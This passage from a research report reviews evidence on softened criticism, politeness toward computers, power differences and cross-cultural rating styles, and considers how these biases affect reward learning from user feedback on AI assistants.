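For four readers, the formula gives about 0.86 and 0.92, and the team found 0.85 and 0.91. Readers also needed surprisingly little text. A single physician who read only the first three reports on each resident reached 0.66 and 0.60.

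Residents can also decode these comments. In *Cracking the code*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues asked 12 second-year residents to rank 48 residents from an earlier year by the comments supervisors had written about them. Reliability was 0.56 for one reader and 0.84 for the average of four. The residents' rankings correlated at 0.90 with faculty rankings, though that figure presumably compares averages, since individual readers agree much less closely. So residents, whose face supervisors may have been protecting, could often tell what supervisors thought, at least of other residents. The researchers did not ask them to interpret comments on their own work, where they might have been less willing to see bad news.

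These results show that insiders do better than chance, but they probably overstate how well someone could decode a single softened remark. Each reader had several comments on the same resident, usually by different supervisors, and some were plain enough that anyone could rank them, such as "absolutely outstanding" above "good". Agreement among readers also doesn't prove accuracy, since readers who share a wrong idea about what "solid" means will still agree.

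Checking accuracy requires another measure of the resident. Sherbino's *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read* summarises an earlier study by the group of 903 reports on 63 residents. Residents' scores from their first two years correlated at about 0.6 with their ranking in the third year. The comments did not improve the prediction, perhaps because they mostly repeated the information in the scores.

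*Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* gives more support to the idea that hints carry information. Researchers examined comments from the first six months of training and identified themes, some explicit and some implied, in the comments about residents who later received lower entrustment ratings from their supervisors. The themes came from a single training programme, so a stronger test would be whether they also identify struggling residents in a new group.

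Scores are an imperfect check because a supervisor who softens the comment can soften the score too. In *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 clinical supervisors in Ottawa about why supervisors often pass trainees whose work they consider unsatisfactory. If a supervisor thinks a resident should fail but passes them and writes "solid", the score and the comment will match, and both will overstate the resident's performance.

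### Reading too much into tact

Readers also find criticism where the writer intended none. The physicians in *Reading between the lines* tended to treat "improving" and "developing" as bad signs, because a resident who is improving must have had something to improve. Ginsburg and colleagues noted that a resident could therefore look as bad when a supervisor recorded improvement as when the resident failed to improve. Readers also tended to take a comment with both strengths and weaknesses as a sign of a weak resident, though some supervisors write such comments for everybody.

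A reward learner could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a user loves the speech and suggests one more joke. If the system has learned that advice usually hides disapproval, it will rewrite a speech she wanted to keep.

The physicians knew about the problem and wanted to know who had written each comment, on what kind of rotation and when in the year. Readers need this context more when comments come from different institutions. Thompson Stone, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, interviewed 13 directors of neurology training programmes in the United States about the summaries that medical schools write for applicants. The directors read four examples put together from real summaries. One said that "the word good is one of the worst things that you can say", but was unsure whether a writer who mixed "outstanding", "excellent" and "good" meant to rank the student's skills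 or just wanted to avoid repeating a word. Another worried that writers who didn't know the code might harm students by accident.

This seems to conflict with the high agreement in Toronto, where the readers also came from outside the programme. The Toronto readers may have agreed more because they ranked residents within one programme, whose supervisors presumably shared many habits. The neurology directors had to compare students across schools, and the same word can mean different things at different schools. *Reading between the lines* cites an earlier study of applications to a radiology programme in which no school used "excellent" for its top category of students, and most would use it for a student ranked below the middle of the year.

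Recommendation letters are harder still to decode, because applicants usually choose writers who like them. *Telling by omission* examines 114 letters for applicants to an English PhD programme. The letter writers used modal verbs in consistent ways to hedge predictions about applicants, and they framed information that might hurt an applicant in regular ways.

Writers leave some of that information out entirely. Penn State's *The Role of Criticism* describes a survey, mostly of doctoral-level psychologists, about letters for students entering clinical practice. It found that 12.4% said they would leave out a student's alcohol or drug abuse, and 43.2% said they would not mention anxiety or depression. Those who leave out depression may be respecting the student's privacy and think no less of the student. Readers can't distinguish this from a tactful omission, or from the much more common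 case in which there was nothing to report. Similarly, someone who doesn't mention the middle of Marta's speech may dislike it or have no complaint.

### Tact or doubt

Suppose somebody tells you that some people hated your speech. "Some" normally implies "not all", but a kind person might also say "some" when everyone hated it. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, found that people were less likely to conclude "not all" when the statement threatened the listener's face. A second experiment ruled out a competing explanation. Listeners therefore treat a weak word as possible tact, at least when researchers ask them directly.

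Decoding softened criticism seems to take effort. Outside delicate situations, people usually find it quicker and easier to understand "some" as "some and possibly all". *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts* reports the opposite for polite remarks. A threat to face made people more likely to choose the "possibly all" reading but also made that reading slower and harder to reach, as shown by response times and a task that loaded people's attention. The cause is disputed. Mazzarella's data suggest that people slow down when judging whether to accept the claim, not when working out what the sentence means. Either way, a busy listener may well take the remark literally.

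The same ambiguity arises when doctors give uncertain diagnoses. As *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* explains, a doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, and save "probably" for when she is quite certain. Patients often see through the understatement, and those who take it literally will underestimate the danger. But another doctor may say "possibly" because she does not know, and patients who automatically assume she means "probably" would be frightened needlessly.

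Speech offers clues that text lacks. *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* reports eight experiments on whether a long pause, or the word "well", helps people interpret remarks such as "some people hated your idea". Pauses worked better, apparently because they specifically signal bad news. A chat log keeps the word "well" but usually loses the pause. Typing time is an unreliable substitute, because a user may take longer to reply for unrelated reasons, such as an interruption.

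These misunderstandings matter most when the stakes are high. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* reviews evidence that politeness creates confusion about what people mean, with examples such as an emergency in flight or a patient's choice of treatment. Such confusion is also especially likely in these situations. If a user thinks a colleague wrote a draft that came from an assistant, she has more reason to care about its faults when it is a eulogy than when it is a birthday card, but she may also find them harder to mention to the colleague.

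Learners miss softened criticism in ordinary classrooms too. Hyland and Hyland (2001), in *Sugaring the pill*, studied the written feedback two teachers gave to students learning to write in English. Praise was the teachers' most common kind of comment, but they often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion. They also hedged and asked questions, and some students failed to understand comments because the wording was too indirect.

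The people giving the feedback may not realise this has happened. Schaerer and colleagues (2018) found in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* that managers overestimated how accurately employees had understood their feedback, especially when it was negative. The user who asked for a tighter ending may likewise believe she made it clear that the speech is poor. When the next draft comes back just as generic, she will probably think the assistant ignored her.

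## Whether people soften criticism of machines, and how power changes it

So far, this report has mostly covered people who soften criticism when talking to or about other people. A developer who corrects for tact in feedback on an AI system assumes that people are tactful to software too. If they aren't, the correction adds error, because it marks down a "good" that a chatbot user meant sincerely.

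### Rating a computer to its face

Someone who asks "how did I do?" gets kinder answers than a third party who asks "how did he do?" In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two 30-person experiments to test whether the same is true of computers. Participants did a task with a computer and then rated its performance. Some answered on that computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. The computer communicated in text in the first experiment and spoke in the second. In both experiments, people who answered on the computer they had worked with gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less.

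The design is useful for reward inference because it doesn't require anyone to reveal a private opinion. All the groups did the same task, so on average they should have thought equally well of the computer. Any difference between the groups' ratings is probably due to where they gave them.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment, published in 1994. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines even though they know better. The computer showed participants 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and told everyone that they had got eight answers right. It also praised its own teaching, so that participants would know which opinion was polite. They then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair".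 The ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 when participants gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one, a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations. Effects this large are rare in social psychology, and each group had only about ten people. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they find.

Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people at a Dutch university. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers. The group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, which rules out a gap close to the original size but not a small one. The ratings also varied by about the same amount in both groups, whereas in 1994 they varied less among participants who answered on the same computer.

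Her explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a computer that taught and praised was a novelty. She notes that later researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. The 2003 result doesn't fit her account well, since few people can have been used to chatbots by then. Her experiment tested one technology at one point in time, so it can't show that novelty is what changed.

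Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both computers because people now expect computers to be connected, and so may have assumed that the first could access whatever they entered on the second. Both of her averages are close to the 5.6 from the group that was supposedly being polite in 1994, but this could also be because Dutch students in 2022 simply liked the tutor more.

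If the novelty explanation is right, any correction for politeness to machines will become outdated. A developer who measured how much people flattered a new kind of assistant, and kept subtracting that amount for years, would eventually underestimate how much they liked it.

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an open-science database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1999 experiments and classes it as failed. In that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students at a German military university chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The students then rated Pepper aloud when asked by Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet. On a scale from one to five, Pepper's average likability was 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was statistically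 significant.

"Failed" slightly overstates this result. The confidence interval for the gap between the two robots runs from −0.07 to 0.88 standard deviations, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The conversation covered pets and favourite colours, which gave the students little to criticise. The students may also have had a human listener in mind, since they averaged 3.3 out of 5 when asked how much they had thought of the human behind the machine.

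Schneider (2022) did find kinder ratings in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*. Half of his 100 participants had never used a voice assistant. An Amazon Echo smart speaker asked each person 25 questions about student life. It then thanked them, apologised that something had gone wrong, or blamed them for giving answers that made no sense. Finally, it asked them to rate it aloud from one to seven, and they repeated the ratings in writing on a separate computer.

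| What the Echo did | Friendliness, told to the Echo | Friendliness, on the computer | Competence, told to the Echo | Competence, on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanked the participant | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apologised | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blamed the participant | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

People rated the Echo about 0.4 points friendlier when they were talking to it, but no more competent. The friendliness gap was widest for the version that blamed them, which is what we would expect if people soften their worst opinions most, but the differences between the three versions' gaps were well within what chance would produce.

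Participants still showed their displeasure when speaking to the Echo. They rated the blaming version 0.84 points less friendly than the polite one, compared with 1.02 points on the computer, so someone who took the spoken ratings literally would have recovered most of the difference.

The 0.4 points may not have been due to politeness. Participants always answered the Echo first, aloud, and the computer second, in writing. People may be more generous aloud than in writing, or the participants may have thought less of the Echo after a few minutes' reflection.

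In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people each performed seven tasks on a pocket organiser or a smartphone. They reported fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what politeness would predict. Seeing the device may have reminded them of its faults. The sample was small, but counting dislikes comes closer to measuring criticism than averaging adjective ratings does.

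None of these findings supports a large fixed correction for politeness to machines. Based on the more recent results, a developer might correct by a few tenths of a point when people rate how pleasant a system is, and make no correction when they rate how well it works.

### How people address chatbots

Participants in an experiment have to give an opinion, while ordinary users can type what they like. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on ordinary users' tone. It analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the team never read the conversations. Anthropic used a tool called Clio, which labels each conversation with a language model, and gave the team the totals.

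The model labelled 81.5% of conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. "Blunt" means terse commands or bare requests that neither use softening language nor acknowledge what the assistant produced. "Polite" covers "please" and "thank you", hedging, and appreciation of the answers. "Deferential" describes users who apologise or hedge so much that they subordinate their own authority.

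These labels describe the overall tone of a conversation, and much of what people type to an assistant is not criticism. "Write a retirement speech for Marta" is blunt by this definition but contains no opinion. A user could give ten such commands and then soften her only complaint, and the model might still reasonably label the conversation blunt.

The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. For each type of label, the team compared a model's choices with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The choices matched 56% of the time at first. The team then rewrote the instructions until the model matched them on all ten, but agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations.

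Still, a model checking for softening language found it typical of few conversations, which suggests that users seldom hedge to Claude or wrap complaints in praise. This is weaker evidence about omission and faint praise, which add no polite words for a model to detect. "Fine" could be a blunt user's honest verdict or a way to end the conversation. Omission and faint praise are also among the devices that most mislead a literal reader.

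Other labels in the same data suggest that users will say when something is wrong. Friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 78.7% of those, the user acted on it, for instance by correcting the assistant, rewording the request or supplying missing material. Like the teachers in the teaching game, users have a practical reason to speak plainly, because the assistant is more likely to fix a fault they mention. The friction led to progress in 76.8% of conversations where users corrected a factual error and in 81.5% of those where they challenged the assistant's reasoning.

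That leaves 21.3% of the conversations with friction, or about one in ten of all conversations. In these, users did things such as changing the subject or expressing vague dissatisfaction without saying what to fix. A reward learner can infer little from this feedback, whether or not the users were being tactful. For chatbots, silence may therefore cause more false approval than kind wording does.

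Suppose that only the 6% of conversations labelled polite or deferential contain softened opinions, and that softening adds three points to a score out of ten. The average over all conversations would then rise by 0.18 points. But a system that keeps a separate profile for each user, as VARS does, would be off by the full three points for a user who is always polite. The politest users would be harmed most, because their assistants would get the weakest signal to improve.

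Comparisons also suggest that people are less polite to machines than to each other. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) cites an analysis of customer-service conversations in which users were 14.5% less polite to language-model assistants than to human agents. Their messages were also 5.3% less grammatically fluent and 1.4% less varied in vocabulary, so part of the drop in politeness may be general carelessness. The analysis covered only each user's first message, sent before the agent had done anything to criticise.

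People may also feel less need to protect their own face when criticising a machine. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants could share an emotional experience with a chatbot or with a person. The roughly 1,300 who chose the chatbot rated it 1.17 standard deviations less judgmental than a human partner, while the roughly 600 who chose a person rated the two equally non-judgmental. Sharing an emotional experience is different from criticising a draft, but someone who hedges for fear of looking harsh or ignorant has less reason to hedge if she thinks nobody is judging her. Because the two groups differed, findings from keen chatbot users may not apply to people who have to use one at work.

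People also seem to show less consideration for a machine listener. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of social mindfulness, which measures whether people make choices that leave options open for others. Participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots.

A more decisive experiment would give people the same poor retirement speech, telling half that a colleague wrote it and half that an AI assistant did. Each person would rate the speech in confidence, then write comments for its supposed author. If the confidential ratings matched but the comments for the colleague were kinder, the difference would measure how much less tact people show to machines. No published study appears to have done this. Until one does, the evidence favours assuming that most users are fairly plain with chatbots. It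 also favours looking for softening in particular users instead of correcting everyone's feedback for it.

### When the interviewer has a stake

The people who make a machine sometimes ask users for feedback on it themselves. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much this can shift a user's choice. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite science institute. Each man watched a short music video on two identical phones, one after the other, and said which looked better or whether they looked the same. In most interviews, the interviewer mentioned that one of the phones used her new video player.

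In the first experiment, the two clips were identical, but only 56 of 200 men said they looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The ratio was lowest, at 1.7 to 1, when a local woman interviewed students. Among drivers, it was 2.1 to 1 when the local woman interviewed them and reached 5 to 1 when a foreign woman did so through a translator. With samples of 50, the difference between the two driver groups could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about 13% of the time if the interviewer had no effect.

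For the second experiment, the team made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. In some interviews, the interviewer said that the worse clip was playing on her new player. The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry model to the men's choices, leaving out the men who saw no difference. Dell and colleagues did not make this calculation.

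| Who was watching | Whose player showed the worse clip | Preferred worse | Preferred better | Same | Inferred reward, worse minus better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's in particular | 4 | 38 | 8 | −2.3 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 | +0.4 |
| Students | Nobody's in particular | 1 | 47 | 2 | −3.9 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 | −1.3 |

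With the foreign interviewer, 54% of the drivers preferred the blurry clip and 38% the sharp one. That lead could be chance (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't show that most drivers in this position would choose the worse video. But the rise in the number of men who preferred the blurry clip, from 4 to 27, is far too large to be chance. A system that learned from the third row would treat blur as a slight improvement.

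Kindness cancels out of a comparison only if the rater is equally kind about both options. These men favoured one option because of whose it was, so the inferred reward includes that bias. A company risks the same bias if it tells its raters which of two answers came from its new model, as the interviewer did with her remark about her new player.

Dell and colleagues concluded that participants seemed to believe what they said. Many gave detailed reasons, and one student praised the frame rate and resolution of a clip identical to the one he had just rejected. If they did believe it, the interviewer's remark had changed their opinions, as flattery from an assistant can, and asking them in private afterwards would not recover the original ones.

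The explanations are not strong evidence of sincerity, though. The interviewer asked every participant to explain his choice, so even a man who was only being polite needed a reason. One participant asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion wasn't the right one, which suggests that her reaction mattered to him. Everyone answered face to face, so the experiment cannot distinguish a changed opinion from a polite answer. In either case, a system inferring rewards from these answers learns the wrong thing about the video, but the remedy depends on whether the participant changed his opinion or was being polite.

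People often cite the study as evidence about power, but it is weaker on that point. The drivers had much lower social status than the foreign interviewer, but they also had less experience with smartphones, and more of them missed the difference between the clips when nobody had a stake in either one. The students were close to the interviewers in status, yet their inferred reward moved by about 2.5, almost as much as the drivers' 2.6. The student figure is very imprecise because only one student preferred the worse clip at baseline.

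The best evidence that power matters is that drivers chose the worse clip more often when interviewed by the foreign interviewer than by the local one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). This comparison doesn't isolate power, because the foreign interviewer was also white and had a translator beside her, so the drivers faced two people instead of one.

### Softened warnings in the cockpit

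Rank is easier to study on an aircraft, where a captain commands a first officer and recorders preserve what they say. In *The quantitative study of communicative success*, the linguist Charlotte Linde (1988) examined transcripts from accidents and flight simulators. Crew members softened their speech more when addressing a superior. The suggestions captains did not act on also tended to be more softened than the ones they did.

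The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu later described flight situations to pilots and asked what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake. Captains tended to give commands, such as "turn thirty degrees right," while first officers tended to hint, for example by remarking that the weather ahead looked bad. Both ranks responded to the same situations, so the difference is unlikely to come from captains having more serious problems to raise. Part of it may reflect the job, though, since captains are expected to give orders.

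First officers soften what they tell captains even though both would be in the crash if the captain misunderstood. This is more surprising than a polite product rating, because the rater loses nothing by being polite. It also weakens the argument that people will speak plainly whenever they stand to benefit.

Linde found that crews softened their remarks less once they recognised an emergency. This complicates the idea that people soften criticism most when it is most serious. Serious criticism hurts more, but urgency leaves less time for tact and makes bluntness easier to excuse. Feedback to an AI system is rarely urgent, so a developer can't count on urgency to make people speak plainly.

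### Users, paid raters and people under a system's authority

Ordinary users have little to fear from a chatbot, so the power term in the weight formula should be close to zero. The relation between users and chatbots also has the most direct evidence, from the rating experiments and the tone of real conversations, and most of it suggests that users soften their criticism little. They might still soften it for reasons other than power. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might do so out of affection, and a user who knows the developer might do so to spare the developer's feelings.

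None of these studies included paid raters, who may depend on the company for more work. The interviews in Bangalore come closest because the men favoured a product they associated with the interviewer, but they did not depend on the interviewer for a living.

Depending on the company may not make a rater kinder. It gives her a reason to report whatever she thinks the company wants, which may not be approval. If the company rewards her for finding faults, her safest course is to report some, including a few that don't bother her. If it checks her answers against those of other raters, she may try to guess what they will say. Comparing two unlabelled answers should reduce the bias, because she has fewer clues about what the company wants.

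Some systems have authority over the people who evaluate them, such as an app that assigns jobs to a driver, a program that grades a student's essays, or an automated process that decides a benefits claim. The computer in the 1994 experiment marked participants' tests, and Schneider's Echo rejected some people's answers, but nothing important depended on either. Neither experiment compared a system that had authority with one that didn't.

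The nearest evidence comes from people who depend on human institutions. Dell and colleagues cite Bernhart and colleagues' study of Indonesian health centres, where government workers collected data on patient satisfaction and patients' reluctance to criticise hindered the work. The patients were judging a service they might need again, and the government that provided it was asking the questions. A driver who rates the app that assigns her jobs is in much the same position. Like a first officer, she answers to the party she is criticising.

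Approval is probably most likely to be overestimated here, although this is an inference from how people treat human superiors. The driver has reason to fear the consequences of complaining, particularly under her own account. She also can't easily leave. A dissatisfied chatbot user may switch to another product, which gives the developer evidence of dissatisfaction that her polite comments did not. The driver keeps accepting jobs because she needs the money, so her behaviour suggests the same approval as her five-star rating. That agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

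## How criticism and rating habits differ between cultures

A company that collects feedback on an assistant worldwide will find that users in some countries seem happier with it than users in others. The assistant may suit those users better, but they may also word their complaints more gently or give higher ratings to everything. The two habits need separate treatment, because a country's reputation for politeness doesn't predict both. Japanese reviewers soften written criticism heavily, yet in one survey of 26 countries, Japanese respondents were the least inclined to agree with the statements they were given.

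### How people word criticism

In 1981 the linguists Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper had German and British speakers act out situations that called for a complaint or a request. They rated each complaint on an eight-level scale of directness, according to how openly the speaker named the problem, condemned it and blamed the listener. The Germans most often used level six, in which the speaker says outright that the listener's action was bad. The British spread their complaints fairly evenly over levels three to six.

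Directness in this sense is different from negative sentiment. The scale ranks "Did you wear my blouse by any chance?" as more direct than "Terrible, this stain won't ever come off" because the question implicates the listener. A literal reader would penalise only the remark about the stain. So even if Germans complain more directly, their complaints won't necessarily get lower sentiment scores.

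Much of the research cited on cultural directness does not cover criticism. The best-known project, led by Shoshana Blum-Kulka, compared requests and apologies in languages including Hebrew, German and Canadian French. Someone who asks for favours bluntly may still criticise gently, since requests and criticism mainly threaten different kinds of face. Some studies of complaints find little difference between cultures. *You don’t seem to know how to work* compared spoken complaints by Malay speakers and expatriate English speakers in Brunei and found no significant difference in surface directness.

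*Criticism and politeness strategies in academic review discourse* (Diani, 2017) compared long book review articles from linguistics journals, 30 in English and 38 in Italian, with about the same total number of words in each language.

| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms found | 354 | 68 |
| Share softened | 42% | 65% |
| Softened with praise | 56% | 52% |
| Softened with a suggestion | 10% | 39% |
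| Softened with a hedge | 34% | 9% |

The last three rows are shares of the softened criticisms. A program that looked for hedges would catch a third of them in English and fewer than a tenth in Italian. But the biggest difference is in the first row. If the Italian reviewers had as many private objections as the English ones, they left most of them out, and no analysis of their wording could recover the omitted objections.

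They may simply have liked the books more. Because Diani did not measure private opinion, her study cannot rule this out. Her search also started from openly critical words such as "failure", so it could miss criticism in neutral language. Journal policy, as well as culture, may have contributed to the difference, since the English journals encouraged critical discussion while the Italian ones gave reviewers no instructions. Diani also cites Hyland's study of ordinary English book reviews, which are shorter, where reviewers softened 65% of their criticisms. That matches the Italian figure, so changing the genre within English made as much difference as changing the language.

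In *Criticisms in English and Japanese in Academic Writing*, Itakura and Tsui examined 20 reviews in each language. They found that 34% of the 170 English criticisms were unsoftened, compared with 25% of the 118 Japanese criticisms. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

The reviewers differed more clearly in how they softened criticism. One Japanese reviewer regretted that a book had no index, called her remark superfluous, and begged readers to forgive her immature understanding. Another described a book's unanswered questions as "homework" that the author had set for the next generation. A literal reader might count "immature" against the book and miss that "homework" was a criticism. Itakura and Tsui (2011), in *Evaluation in academic discourse*, add that English reviewers build rapport mainly through praise, whereas Japanese reviewers use apology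 and self-denigration. A rule that identifies criticism by praise followed by "but" therefore suits English reviews better.

People hedge praise as well as criticism. Kim (2023), in *Sorry, I don’t good English*, collected comments that 19 Japanese university students wrote on classmates' English essays. The students used "I think" or its Japanese equivalent with about a third of their praise. A system that treated "I think" as a sign of hidden criticism would have scored many sincere compliments too low.

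Only 10 of the Japanese students' 199 negative comments were blunt. The share was about 4% when they wrote in Japanese and 6% when they wrote in English, so they were about as indirect in either language. A developer who applied an "English" correction to everything written in English would have misread these students' comments. The figures do not show that Japanese students are unusually tactful, because Kim had no comparison group and counted every suggestion and question as softened, even a bare question mark. Students elsewhere might also look very polite by those rules.

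Asian writers do not always criticise less directly. Itakura and Tsui cite Kong's comparison of research articles, in which Chinese writers assessed other people's ideas more explicitly than English-language writers did and softened their assessments less often.

### Whether face works the same way everywhere

Brown and Levinson claimed that people everywhere want both approval and freedom from imposition. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988) that the wish to be left alone explains little of Japanese politeness, which depends more on acknowledging one's place among other people. Her example was *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, a common phrase for introducing oneself that asks the listener to treat the speaker well. The phrase imposes on a stranger by Brown and Levinson's account, but in Japan it is courteous because it honours the listener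 as someone worth depending on.

Sachiko Ide argued in *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) that Brown and Levinson's politeness theory describes speakers who choose polite wording to achieve something, while Japanese speakers often use the form the situation requires. In Japanese, even a remark about what day it is needs a verb form that suits the listener's standing. Yueguo Gu objected in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that Chinese politeness is a social norm under which people should lower themselves and raise others. Pressing a guest to stay for dinner can be good manners, although it leaves the guest less free to refuse.

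Defenders reply that the theory allows cultures to differ over which acts are threatening, since Brown and Levinson expected the details of face to vary between cultures. Fukada and Asato, in *Universal Politeness Theory* (2004), also argued that the formula for the weight of a threat can explain Japanese honorifics, the forms that show respect. When the listener ranks far above the speaker, distance and power keep the total weight high, so the speaker needs a respectful form even for a trivial remark, such as mentioning that it is Saturday.

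This reply may save the formula, but it doesn't help a system that treats respectful forms as signs of a hidden complaint. If rank determines the form, an employee will use it whether she loves the director's speech or hates it, so the form gives no information about her opinion. The system would lower its estimate whenever she praised the director, and it would miss criticism that she expressed by belittling herself. Adding the second culture's devices to its list would reduce the misses, but the system would still need to learn how often each device accompanies approval.

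### How people use rating scales

Response styles include tending to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content, and favouring the middle or the ends of a rating scale. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) measured how often people chose the middle or the ends among 5,162 pupils aged about 16 or 17, who answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the average number of times a pupil chose each kind of answer, with the standard deviation in brackets.

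| Pupils in | Midpoint (4) | Extremes (1 or 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 (7.5) | 13.0 (9.7) |
| Taiwan | 15.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (8.2) |
| Canada | 12.7 (4.9) | 12.9 (7.4) |
| United States | 11.7 (5.5) | 15.0 (8.0) |

On average, Japanese pupils chose the midpoint on about five more of the 57 questions than American pupils did. But pupils in the same country differed a great deal. The published test statistics imply that country accounted for about 10% of the variation in midpoint answers and only 2% of the variation in extreme ones. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Japanese pupil would use the midpoint more often than a randomly chosen American in about 72% of pairs, and the American would use the extremes more often in only about 56%.

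Chen and colleagues also checked whether these habits had distorted their comparisons between countries. They merged the three points at each end of the scale, so that a 5 counted the same as a 7, and then repeated the analysis without the midpoint answers. Most differences between East Asian and North American pupils remained. The number of significant differences between Canada and the United States fell by more than a third, probably because those differences were already small. Developers therefore have the most reason to suspect response styles when two countries' averages are close. Merging the points would not correct for a habit of agreeing, however, because a mild "no" given as a mild "yes" would still be counted as agreement.

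In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) reports from her survey of 26 countries that respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest agreement, the highest disagreement and the most midpoint answers. China and Hong Kong also had many midpoint answers but disagreed little, while India and Malaysia showed nearly the opposite pattern. A single correction for "Asian" raters would therefore be wrong for most of them.

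Correcting Japanese ratings based on the country's reputation for softened criticism could make them less accurate. A developer might subtract points to offset the expected politeness, but if Harzing's pattern carries over to ratings of AI, those ratings would already be too low.

These habits depend on the question format, so it is doubtful that the pattern carries over to scoring a chatbot's answers, which is a different task. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between nations changed with the format. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, gave 7,122 adults from 33 nations two kinds of question. One asked how far they agreed with a statement, and the other asked how much they resembled a person in a short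 description. People who agreed readily with the statements were not especially likely to say they resembled the people described. Self-reliant people agreed less with the statements but reported more resemblance.

Researchers also disagree about how much a national habit of agreeing matters. In *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009) reasoned that if people in some countries agree with everything, those countries should score high on unrelated questionnaires, such as one on anxiety and one on loyalty to an employer. Across 18 measures, countries' scores correlated at only 0.096 on average. But Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which different surveys' estimates of each country's tendency to agree correlated at 0.5 to 0.7.

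Both findings can be right. The formula for averaging several physicians' rankings also applies to averaging several questionnaires. If two single measures correlate at 0.096, the average of 18 of them has a reliability of

$$R_{18} = \frac{18 \times 0.096}{1 + 17 \times 0.096} \approx 0.66$$

Neither team made this calculation, but it suggests that a national habit can be steady enough to detect when researchers combine answers to many questions, yet have little effect on any one answer. A developer could then estimate a correction for a country fairly reliably and find that it hardly improves any individual rating.

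### How plain speakers win

Even modest differences in wording can determine what a system learns from pooled feedback. Suppose an assistant can write retirement speeches that either tease the retiree or stay solemn. Half of its users like teasing and dislike solemnity, and the other half have the opposite preference, equally strongly. Everyone calls a speech they like "good". When they dislike one, the first group says "not good" and the second says "okay". The table gives VADER's scores for those words, multiplied by 30 as in the teaching game.

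| | Plain-spoken group | Tactful group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing speech | "good", 13.2 | "okay", 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Solemn speech | "not good", −10.2 | "good", 13.2 | 1.5 |

The users' private opinions are tied, but the system learns to give everyone the teasing speeches that plain-spoken users want, because those users' complaints carry a larger penalty. It would keep doing this until tactful users made up about 79% of the total.

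Differences in how groups use a rating scale can produce the same result even when nobody is being tactful. Suppose the first group, which prefers the teasing speech, gives 7 to speeches it likes and 1 to those it dislikes, while the second, which prefers the solemn one, gives 5 and 3. The teasing speech then averages 5 and the solemn one 3. A group that adds a point to every rating does less harm, as long as its members rate both kinds of speech.

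The bias comes from pooling the two groups' scores. Each group's own scores put its preferred speech first, so a system that learned a separate reward for each group would serve both. Asking people to rank the speeches would also help, because each person has one first choice, however strongly they would praise it. Harzing reports that ranking removed the differences between countries in agreement, midpoint answers and extreme answers, whereas using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one only reduced the differences in midpoint and extreme answers. But ranking discards real differences in strength of feeling. If teasing mildly amused one group and humiliated the other, counting everyone's vote equally would hide that difference.

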